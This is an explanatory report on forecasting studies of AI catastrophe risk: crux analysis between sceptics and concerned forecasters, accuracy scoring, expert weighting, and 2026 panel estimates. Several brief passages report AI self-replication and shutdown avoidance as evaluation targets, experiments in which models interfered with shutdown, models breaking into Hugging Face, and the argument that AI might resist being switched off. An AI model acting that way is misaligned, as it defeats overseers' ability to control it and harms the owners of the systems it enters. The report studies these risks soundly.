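The next possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. All but one were due to be answered by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four.

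For each question, a participant gave the probability of catastrophe (*U*), the probability that the crux would come true (*C*), and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The remaining number follows from the rule

*P*(*U*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*U* given *C*) + *P*(not *C*) × *P*(*U* given not *C*)

Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 15.7% if it does not happen.

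The researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much a participant expects the answer to a question to improve their forecast. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives changes in small probabilities more weight than plain subtraction would. They compared the result with the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice's question has about 2% of the oracle's value, which would put it among the better ones for the concerned group. Some questions had no value. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the project's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic called Eve, who put the risk at 3% and would have kept it there whether or not AI came to play a large part in costly cyberattacks.

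Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, would say that they had halved their estimates. That news would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. Participants did not trust the other side's authorities in the same way.

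Some popular topics of public debate were poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk after learning whether the US economy grew by 4% a year to 2030, or whether the US government required developers to test AI systems before release.

### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The researchers also scored cruxes by how far the answer would bring two people together. The best one concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 had this as their best crux. The median pair, whom the report calls Blake and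 Yael, gave these forecasts:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If the answer is yes, Blake and Yael end up further apart, because Yael's estimate rises by nearly eight points and Blake's hardly moves. They come closer only if the answer is no. To find the expected gap, the researchers blended the two probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

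0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is about 5% smaller than today's 22.7. The Forecasting Research Institute gives a slightly larger fall, to 21.48 points or by 5.35%, because it measured the disagreement on a logarithmic scale and converted the percentage back into points.

The effect is small partly for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of the estimates they might hold later, so they can't expect it to move, on balance, in a particular direction. If Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes is correct, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. It narrows only if Yael has overestimated that chance, which would make a reassuring answer more likely than Yael thinks. Even if Blake's 15% is correct, the expected gap falls only to 20.9 points. The answer should narrow the disagreement more between people who disagreed more about the crux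 itself. Riley, another concerned participant, gave a 55% chance of a yes and Flint, a sceptic, gave 1%, and the researchers expected the answer to remove 23% of their disagreement.

A very low estimate also limits how much a person can expect to change it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The median sceptic thought the METR question had a 1% chance of resolving yes, and would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it did. A yes seemed so unlikely to the sceptics that this increase adds little to the change they could expect.

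The 5% figure is only a rough guide, because people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Supposing it did, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% in the version that took an hour. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular government policies would hardly change their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of the political reaction to GPT-4. The researchers also did not ask how anyone would respond to several surprises at once, which could close more of the gap than one surprise alone.

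### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought developers would very likely build powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' low estimates of risk therefore did not depend on expecting the technology to stall.

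At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of harms that AI might cause over a thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance of at least one severe harm | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
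| Concerned group | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians do not have to be consistent with one another.)

Over the whole period the groups are close, and they disagree mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people long after AI had mastered the rest, as has happened with driving, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a chance of about 20% that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

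The thousand-year agreement is only weak evidence that the forecasts are good, because nobody has a record of accuracy over even eighty years and the set of harms includes outcomes far milder than extinction. It does show that "sceptic" is a misleading word for people who saw a 30% chance of severe harm. One of them called a 1% risk high, and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

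That last comparison is close to the groups' real positions. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%. This 32-fold gap is much smaller than the roughly 170-fold gap for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the disagreement, but a large part remains.

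### Slow change and the fate of other species

The fourth explanation was that the two groups reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans drove large mammals to extinction on most continents, usually without intending to, and AI may do the same to humans. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it would be more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for humanity to survive alongside something much more capable.

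Both starting points use base rates, but for different events. Sceptics looked at earlier technologies, most of which people adopted gradually and many of which prompted fears that did not come true. Concerned participants mostly thought that such comparisons would mislead if AI changes the world as much as they expect. They put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the tournament argument that a system with almost any goal might resist being switched off. Sceptics replied that such long arguments are often wrong and that each step needs evidence.

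One concerned participant, Teshi, explained how this leads to such different numbers. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, so the dispute is over whether extinction or survival requires the long list of steps. Multiplying the probabilities is also unreliable for both sides, because the steps are not independent in practice. A government that fails to notice one danger may well miss the next.

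The preference for theory may come from the subject rather than the people. Another reader of the institute's summary pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why history is a poor guide, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. The project could not test this explanation because it did not examine whether the same people also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues list that as a question for later research.

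### The METR question since 2023

The best crux will not be settled until the end of 2030, but there is already some evidence on it. Evaluations in 2025 generally found that leading models could do many of the individual tasks in self-replication, such as setting up rented computers, but could not reliably complete the whole sequence. In some experiments, models also interfered with attempts to shut them down. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

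These results aren't enough for a yes, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities in real or near-real conditions. But they make the median sceptic's 1% look too low and the concerned group's 25% look more reasonable. The final answer may also depend on what counts as avoiding deactivation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would be enough for a model's remaining copies to start new ones, or whether the model would have to break into secure computing centres and run from there, which is much harder.

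Even a clear yes would leave most of the gap. Going by the 2023 medians, the sceptics' estimate would rise to 1% and the concerned group's would stay at about 25%. One sceptic, James, said in advance that a yes would not necessarily point toward disaster, because the abilities might be weak and the discovery would prompt more safety work. Some concerned participants would have found a yes mildly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

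### What another round of discussion could produce

Officials have little reason to expect that the two sides will settle on one number if they talk for longer. Adversarial collaborations in other fields seldom end in agreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) gave their own journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

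If a panel did agree on a number, that number would probably depend heavily on who was invited. The institute got a gap of about 20 points by inviting people with opposed views, and an organiser who invited only people near 2% could have had near-consensus from the start. Such a meeting would be more useful if each side wrote down, before anyone ran the tests, which results would change its estimate and by how much. The government could then pay for the tests that both sides had named. The METR question shows that these tests would need careful wording, but also that people whose estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred can agree on some of the evidence that matters.

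## The 2025 scoring of the tournament's first resolved questions

Nobody can score the forecasts for 2100 yet, but in September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored participants on 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, apparently treating each deadline as a separate question.

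### Near-equal accuracy

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost the same accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, someone 0.18 standard deviations above the median ranks at about the 57th percentile. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is around the 3rd percentile.

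The two groups had similar accuracy overall, but their errors differed by subject. Both underestimated progress in AI, where the superforecasters were further off, and overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

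The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. People who work on a technology may tend to expect more of it. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because they had picked a field that boomed.

### Medians and simple rules

Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group would have. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a gain over five times the spread between the groups. Taking a median works because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low, so it helps much less when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as both groups did on AI.

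Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for that is weak, and it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

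That explanation limits what anyone can learn about extinction from the scores. The no-change rule implies a zero chance of extinction by 2100, and no government would put that figure in a risk register on the basis of the rule's good results on 38 questions.

### The four AI results

The groups differed most clearly on four questions about AI. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The MATH benchmark consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth question was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

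| | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| *Average* | *9.7%* | *24.6%* | |

The experts were also surprised, but less so. Earlier contests had a similar result. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the forecasts from superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest below the true scores. A year later, the machine-learning researchers' forecasts were better, while the superforecasters' were still too low. But Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, were among the best calibrated. Professional expertise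 in AI was evidently not the only way to forecast these questions well.

### How far the four results should move an official

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn the table into a degree of confidence:

odds after the results = odds before × (probability the experts gave the results ÷ probability the superforecasters gave them)

Suppose an official starts with no preference between the two groups' views of AI progress, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the four results were independent, the official could multiply the ratios in the table:

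2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

The odds would then be 65 to 1 that the experts had the better view, or a confidence of about 98%.

But the results were not independent, because fast progress in language models drove all of them. A superforecaster who saw models do unexpectedly well on MATH would have raised their forecasts for the other three before those results came in. The correct calculation would use these revised forecasts, but participants gave only a separate probability for each result.

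An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and each of the four results has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 2% chance if it is slow. One forecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance and another gives it 29%. The first then gives any single result a probability of 9.8% and the second gives it 24.6%, almost exactly the averages in the table. Multiplying these probabilities as if the results were independent favours the second forecaster by about 40 to 1. But the first forecaster's actual probability of all four results is 0.10 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%, and the second's is 0.29 × 0.8⁴, or 11.9%, so the correct ratio is only 2.9 to 1. The ratio is this much smaller because the first result is already strong evidence that progress is fast, so the other three add very little.

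The true factor is probably higher than three, since the tests do not measure identical abilities. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) studied the same problem in panels whose test questions covered related subjects. In three panels on political violence, terrorism, and oil and economic growth, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the four AI results overlap to the same degree, they carry about as much information as two and a half independent results, and the factor falls from 65 to about 12. AI benchmarks probably overlap more than that, so a range of three to 12 seems reasonable. An official who began without a preference would end up 75% to 92% confident in the experts' view of AI progress.

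Calleo also points out that when several outcomes share a cause that departs from what everybody expected, a well-calibrated person can score terribly after being wrong about only one thing. This partly defends the superforecasters, who may have made one mistake, about the speed of AI, that was counted four times, though it was a large mistake about the subject that matters most here.

If the official used these odds to weight the two estimates of extinction by 2100, the result would change less than one might expect. Equal weights on 0.38% and 3% give 1.7%. Weights of three to one in favor of the 3% estimate give 2.3%, and weights of 65 to one give just under 3%. Using the odds this way also means assuming that the group that better judges AI's speed also better judges its danger.

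### From speed to extinction

The organisers gathered some evidence on that assumption in a survey after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023. They asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning that cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had changed the world about as profoundly. They also asked about "transformative AI", defined as AI that raises world output in some year to at least 15% above the previous record. Hadshar gives the median estimates of extinction risk.

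| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Experts' estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| AGI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

(The estimates in the top row are lower than the tournament's headline figures because they include only people who answered the later survey.)

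When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the gap between their estimates for 2100 fell only from about nine-fold to six-fold. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive also suggest that timing explains only a small part of the gap. In Hadshar's post on AI timelines, the median probability of AGI by 2070 is 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts, about one and a half times as high. Multiplying that difference by the remaining six-fold gap gives the original nine-fold gap. If the superforecasters had raised their estimates in proportion to the experts' higher probability of AGI, their 0.225% would have become about 0.35%, still far below the experts' 2%.

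But in the table's other rows, the gap narrows to a factor of three if both groups assume explosive economic growth, and to less than a factor of two if they also look ahead to 2200. The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 project likewise disagreed much less about the long run than about this century.

The survey is weak evidence, however, partly because the organisers changed the question. In the tournament they asked about extinction caused by AI, under a strict definition, but in the survey they asked for the chance of human extinction without defining it or mentioning a cause. Respondents who took the survey question literally would have included the risks from nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament medians for extinction from any cause by 2100, with no assumption about AI, were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts in all fields, the same as the survey medians assuming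 AGI. The broader question may therefore explain some or even all of the increase from 0.225% to 1%.

Some respondents also contradicted themselves. The AI experts' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 15%, but when the organisers described the same economic growth without calling it transformative AI and moved the deadline to 2100, the median was 5%. Giving an event thirty more years to happen cannot make it less likely. The superforecasters' answers had the same fault on a smaller scale, at 3.8% and 3%. Respondents received no payment for accuracy. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while the survey was open, so people who answered in January had seen it, unlike those who answered in early November.

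These answers also cast doubt on one of the tournament's more striking results. The AI experts' median of 25% for such growth by 2100 suggested that they and the superforecasters had very different ideas of how AI would affect the economy. That median came from five people, while the 23 AI experts in the survey gave 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The groups may still disagree, since their answers for transformative AI by 2070 were far apart, but the size of the disagreement depends heavily on the wording of the question.

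Superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. In an April–May 2026 survey, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. If the groups had disagreed about extinction mainly because they expected AI to progress at different speeds, most of that gap should have closed by now.

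### Weighting forecasters by past performance

Governments that need one answer from disagreeing experts often use a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, known as the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, list the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency among the bodies that have commissioned such studies. It works roughly as follows:

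1. The analyst asks each expert about the unknown quantities of interest, and also sets test questions from the same field whose true answers the analyst knows or will learn.
2. For every question the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one.
3. The analyst calculates how likely the expert's record on the test questions would be if those percentages were right. About one true answer in ten should fall outside the expert's range. If seven out of ten do, the chance of doing so badly by bad luck alone is about one in 110,000, and the expert gets a very low score.
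4. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, gives no weight to experts below a cut-off, and averages the answers of the rest using the results as weights.

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with four to 21 experts and seven to 17 test questions. When they set the experts' weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the others, the weighted combination had a better overall score than a plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two approaches were equally good, a result that strong would occur about once in a thousand times. The weighted combinations scored better because their ranges were narrower, although they were somewhat less statistically accurate than the plain averages on the held-back questions.

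Officials ask experts in these studies because the true values of the quantities of interest rarely become known, so the lack of an answer on extinction does not by itself rule the method out. But the method does require some reason to believe that people who do well on the test questions will also do better on the real one. A volcanologist's estimates of past eruptions are a sensible test of their estimate of the next, but it is less obvious what would serve as a test for human extinction.

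The tournament's short-range questions do not seem to be one. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their short-range accuracy and compared the quarters' median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The effect on a weighted average follows from simple algebra:

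weighted average = plain average + (covariance of weights and estimates ÷ average weight)

The covariance measures whether people with larger weights tend to give higher or lower estimates. If people's accuracy is unrelated to their estimates of risk, the covariance should be near zero and the weights should, on average, change nothing. The result would then depend on how many superforecasters and how many experts the organiser invited, which is the problem the weights were supposed to solve.

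The result could be worse in a small panel, because Cooke's weights are often extremely unequal. In the political violence study that Calleo reanalysed, the standard method gave 98% of the weight to one of 15 experts, and in the study of oil and growth it gave all the weight to one of six. A panel on AI extinction could publish a single person's estimate, which might be 0.01% or 20%, because that person had forecast the price of hydrogen well.

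Forecasting skill may still be relevant to estimating extinction risk, despite the lack of correlation. Each participant answered only some of the short-range questions, so luck strongly affected individual scores, which pushes any correlation toward zero. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI differed from everyone else only in their forecasts of the distant future. If so, accuracy on short-range questions provides little evidence about whether their worry is justified.

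Scoring people only on questions about AI might not solve this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people whom the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked to forecast developments over 2025. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the year's results did not favour either view.

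These forecasters also did better on benchmarks than on AI's effects in the world. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical weapons risk to "high", which it did. An estimate of extinction risk depends much more on judgments about AI's effects than on test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes extending track-record methods to long-range questions as an open problem.

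### What the 2030 questions can settle

AI has moved well past the abilities measured by the four resolved questions. Leading models now do so well on MATH and MMLU that the tests barely distinguish them. On the much harder FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% when the AI Digest opened its survey to about 41% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Models can also complete longer tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours.

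The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought this outcome much more likely.

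Participants also forecast when developers would produce the first publicly known "advanced AI". According to the criteria Hadshar lists, a single system must pass for a person under questioning in a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many expert fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than about 100 hours of play. Current models are clearly strong at answering expert questions and programming. The superforecasters' 90% range for the date was 2035 to 2120 and the AI experts' was 2029 to 2100, so a system that qualified in 2028 would fall before both ranges.

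Some of the economic questions may be more informative about the risk itself than benchmark scores, which measure only what the models can do. By 2030 the institute will be able to check forecasts of the share of people working or looking for work in rich countries, and of the share of US output that comes from software and information services. Both are evidence of how quickly society absorbs AI, which was one of the main disagreements in the tournament. Other questions due that year concern global temperature, solar and wind power, deadly public health emergencies and the use of nuclear weapons.

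The forecasts of extinction by 2030 will also resolve, but they will barely help show which group forecasts better. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 0.0001% and the experts at 0.02%, so humanity's survival would improve the odds in the superforecasters' favour by a factor of only 1.0002. The institute hopes instead to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the rest of the century than less accurate forecasters. If they do, officials would have their first evidence from a track record for preferring one estimate of extinction risk to another, though they would still have to assume that skill over eight years carries over to nearly eighty.

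## The 2026 estimates from a new expert panel and from AI forecasters

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends the same people new forecasting questions about AI roughly once a month. Its May and June 2026 survey included questions about catastrophe, so officials now have newer expert estimates than the tournament's, from a much larger group. Since September 2026 they have also had weekly estimates from AI models. All of these estimates are of catastrophe or smaller harms, not extinction.

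### Who counts as an expert on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they looked for the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, many of them at think tanks. Twenty of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

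This definition of an AI expert is broader than the tournament's. It includes policy researchers who have never trained a model and prominent economists. The mix of professions seems to make little difference to forecasts of AI progress. In the first three surveys, the institute compared pairs of professions 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, somewhat more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. Industry staff did not stand out as expecting faster progress. But those questions were about what AI will do and how widely people will use it, and the professions may disagree more about whether it will kill people.

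Panel members also spend less time on their answers than the tournament's participants did. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and the panel has no equivalent of the tournament's months of debate.

### The experts' estimates of catastrophe

The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked about catastrophes that AI directly causes, and defined a catastrophe much as the tournament had, as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts also gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the medians for the two scenarios, and a later announcement by the institute gives the medians that assume neither.

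| Experts' median for an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high, and the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

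Quoting the 5% as a risk of extinction probably overstates the experts' view several times over. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth of theirs. If similar ratios hold for the panel's experts, their 5% for catastrophe would go with about 1% for extinction, though this relies on other people's ratios and asking the panel directly would be better. The institute's announcement puts Amodei's 25% for extinction in the next few decades next to the experts' 2% for catastrophe by 2050. Catastrophe is more likely than extinction, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between those two numbers.

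For a catastrophe from any cause, the experts gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median was about 30% assuming slow progress and 67% assuming rapid progress. Some experts wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. This overlap is a problem for a risk register that lists pandemics, cyberattacks and AI as separate entries. For example, if terrorists used an AI model to design a pathogen, people could reasonably disagree about whether AI had "directly caused" the deaths.

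### Whether superforecasters still give lower estimates

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives no superforecaster median for catastrophe, so it does not show whether the gap between the groups has narrowed. Both groups did forecast a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. The groups also agreed about the timing, and both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

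This is a real change from the tournament, where the superforecasters were less worried about AI than the experts. But the two groups could agree about a harm event and still disagree about a catastrophe, which would kill about 16 million times as many people as the 50 needed to count as a harm event. The experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, which is about 3% of their 62% estimate for a harm event. If the panel's superforecasters put it at 0.73%, as the tournament's superforecasters did, that would be about 1% of their own estimate for a harm event. The experts' estimate for catastrophe would then be nearly three times the superforecasters', compared with seven times in the tournament, and the gap would have narrowed only because the experts' figure was lower.

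The superforecasters' views have probably changed, however. In the panel's first three surveys, they expected slightly less AI progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 they expected slightly more. The median superforecaster thought AI would reach 80% success by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median expert said 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved in nine months. Large effects need not be harmful, though, and about 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's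 overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

### Why 12% became 5%

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the panel's experts put it at 5%. These are mostly or entirely different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. Only repeated answers from the same people could show a change of mind. The closest available evidence is the repeated question about AI's effect on society, on which the experts moved toward expecting more from AI. They also think that faster progress means more danger, so a large fall in their estimates of catastrophe would be surprising. It is still possible, because someone can expect more powerful AI and also have more confidence in governments, as several of the worried participants did in the 2023 project after seeing the reaction to GPT-4.

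A change of sample explains the difference more easily. The 12% came from 30 people, and the tournament's experts had strong links to effective altruism. Even if those 30 had been a random sample of AI experts, the margin of error around their median would run from the tenth-lowest answer to the twenty-first-lowest, which could be a wide range. The new panel is more than ten times as large, although people who agree to answer monthly surveys about AI are not a random sample either.

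The estimates for 2030 also suggest that the gap comes from who was sampled. The two groups of experts gave similar figures, 0.35% in the tournament and 0.3% on the panel. The panel's figure covers about half as many years, but the tournament's experts expected the risk to rise over time, so most of their 0.35% probably fell in the second half of the period. If experts had become less worried overall, the 2030 figure should have dropped too. Instead, the two groups agree about the next few years and disagree about the rest of the century. The most worried participants in the tournament showed the same pattern, so the simplest explanation is that the tournament recruited a larger share of very worried experts than the panel did.

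Different expectations about the speed of AI progress do not seem to explain the gap. The tournament's experts estimated 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100 while expecting advanced AI in about 2046. The panel's experts come close to those estimates only when they assume that AI surpasses the best humans by 2030.

### The correction to the panel's first report

An official who wants to weight the slow and rapid estimates needs to know how likely each scenario is. The panel's first report, in November 2025, gave a figure for each, but neither is a probability of the kind it described. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a moderate scenario making up the rest.

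The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. That is a forecast of a vote share. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example how far the two can diverge. In a simplified version, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, expects 85% of colleagues to recognise it if it happens, and expects 20% to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The best forecast of the vote share is then

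0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

It is also hard to work backwards from a panelist's answer to the probability they give rapid progress. A panelist who answered 23% and had the same opinion of colleagues would be giving it only about a 5% chance. One who also answered 23%, but expected 60% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happened and 5% if it did not, would be giving it about 33%. The published average doesn't show which of these views panelists held. It also probably mixes answers to different questions, because the scenarios were more than three pages long and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misread the question.

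The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the question because people may dispute in 2030 which scenario came true, whereas a panel vote gives a definite answer that the institute can use to score forecasts. Karger also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the other findings stand, since the problem affected one of 18 questions, but suggested asking people directly for their own probability and adding questions about the vote for scoring. That seems right, because forecasts of a vote are of little use to an official who wants to know what experts believe.

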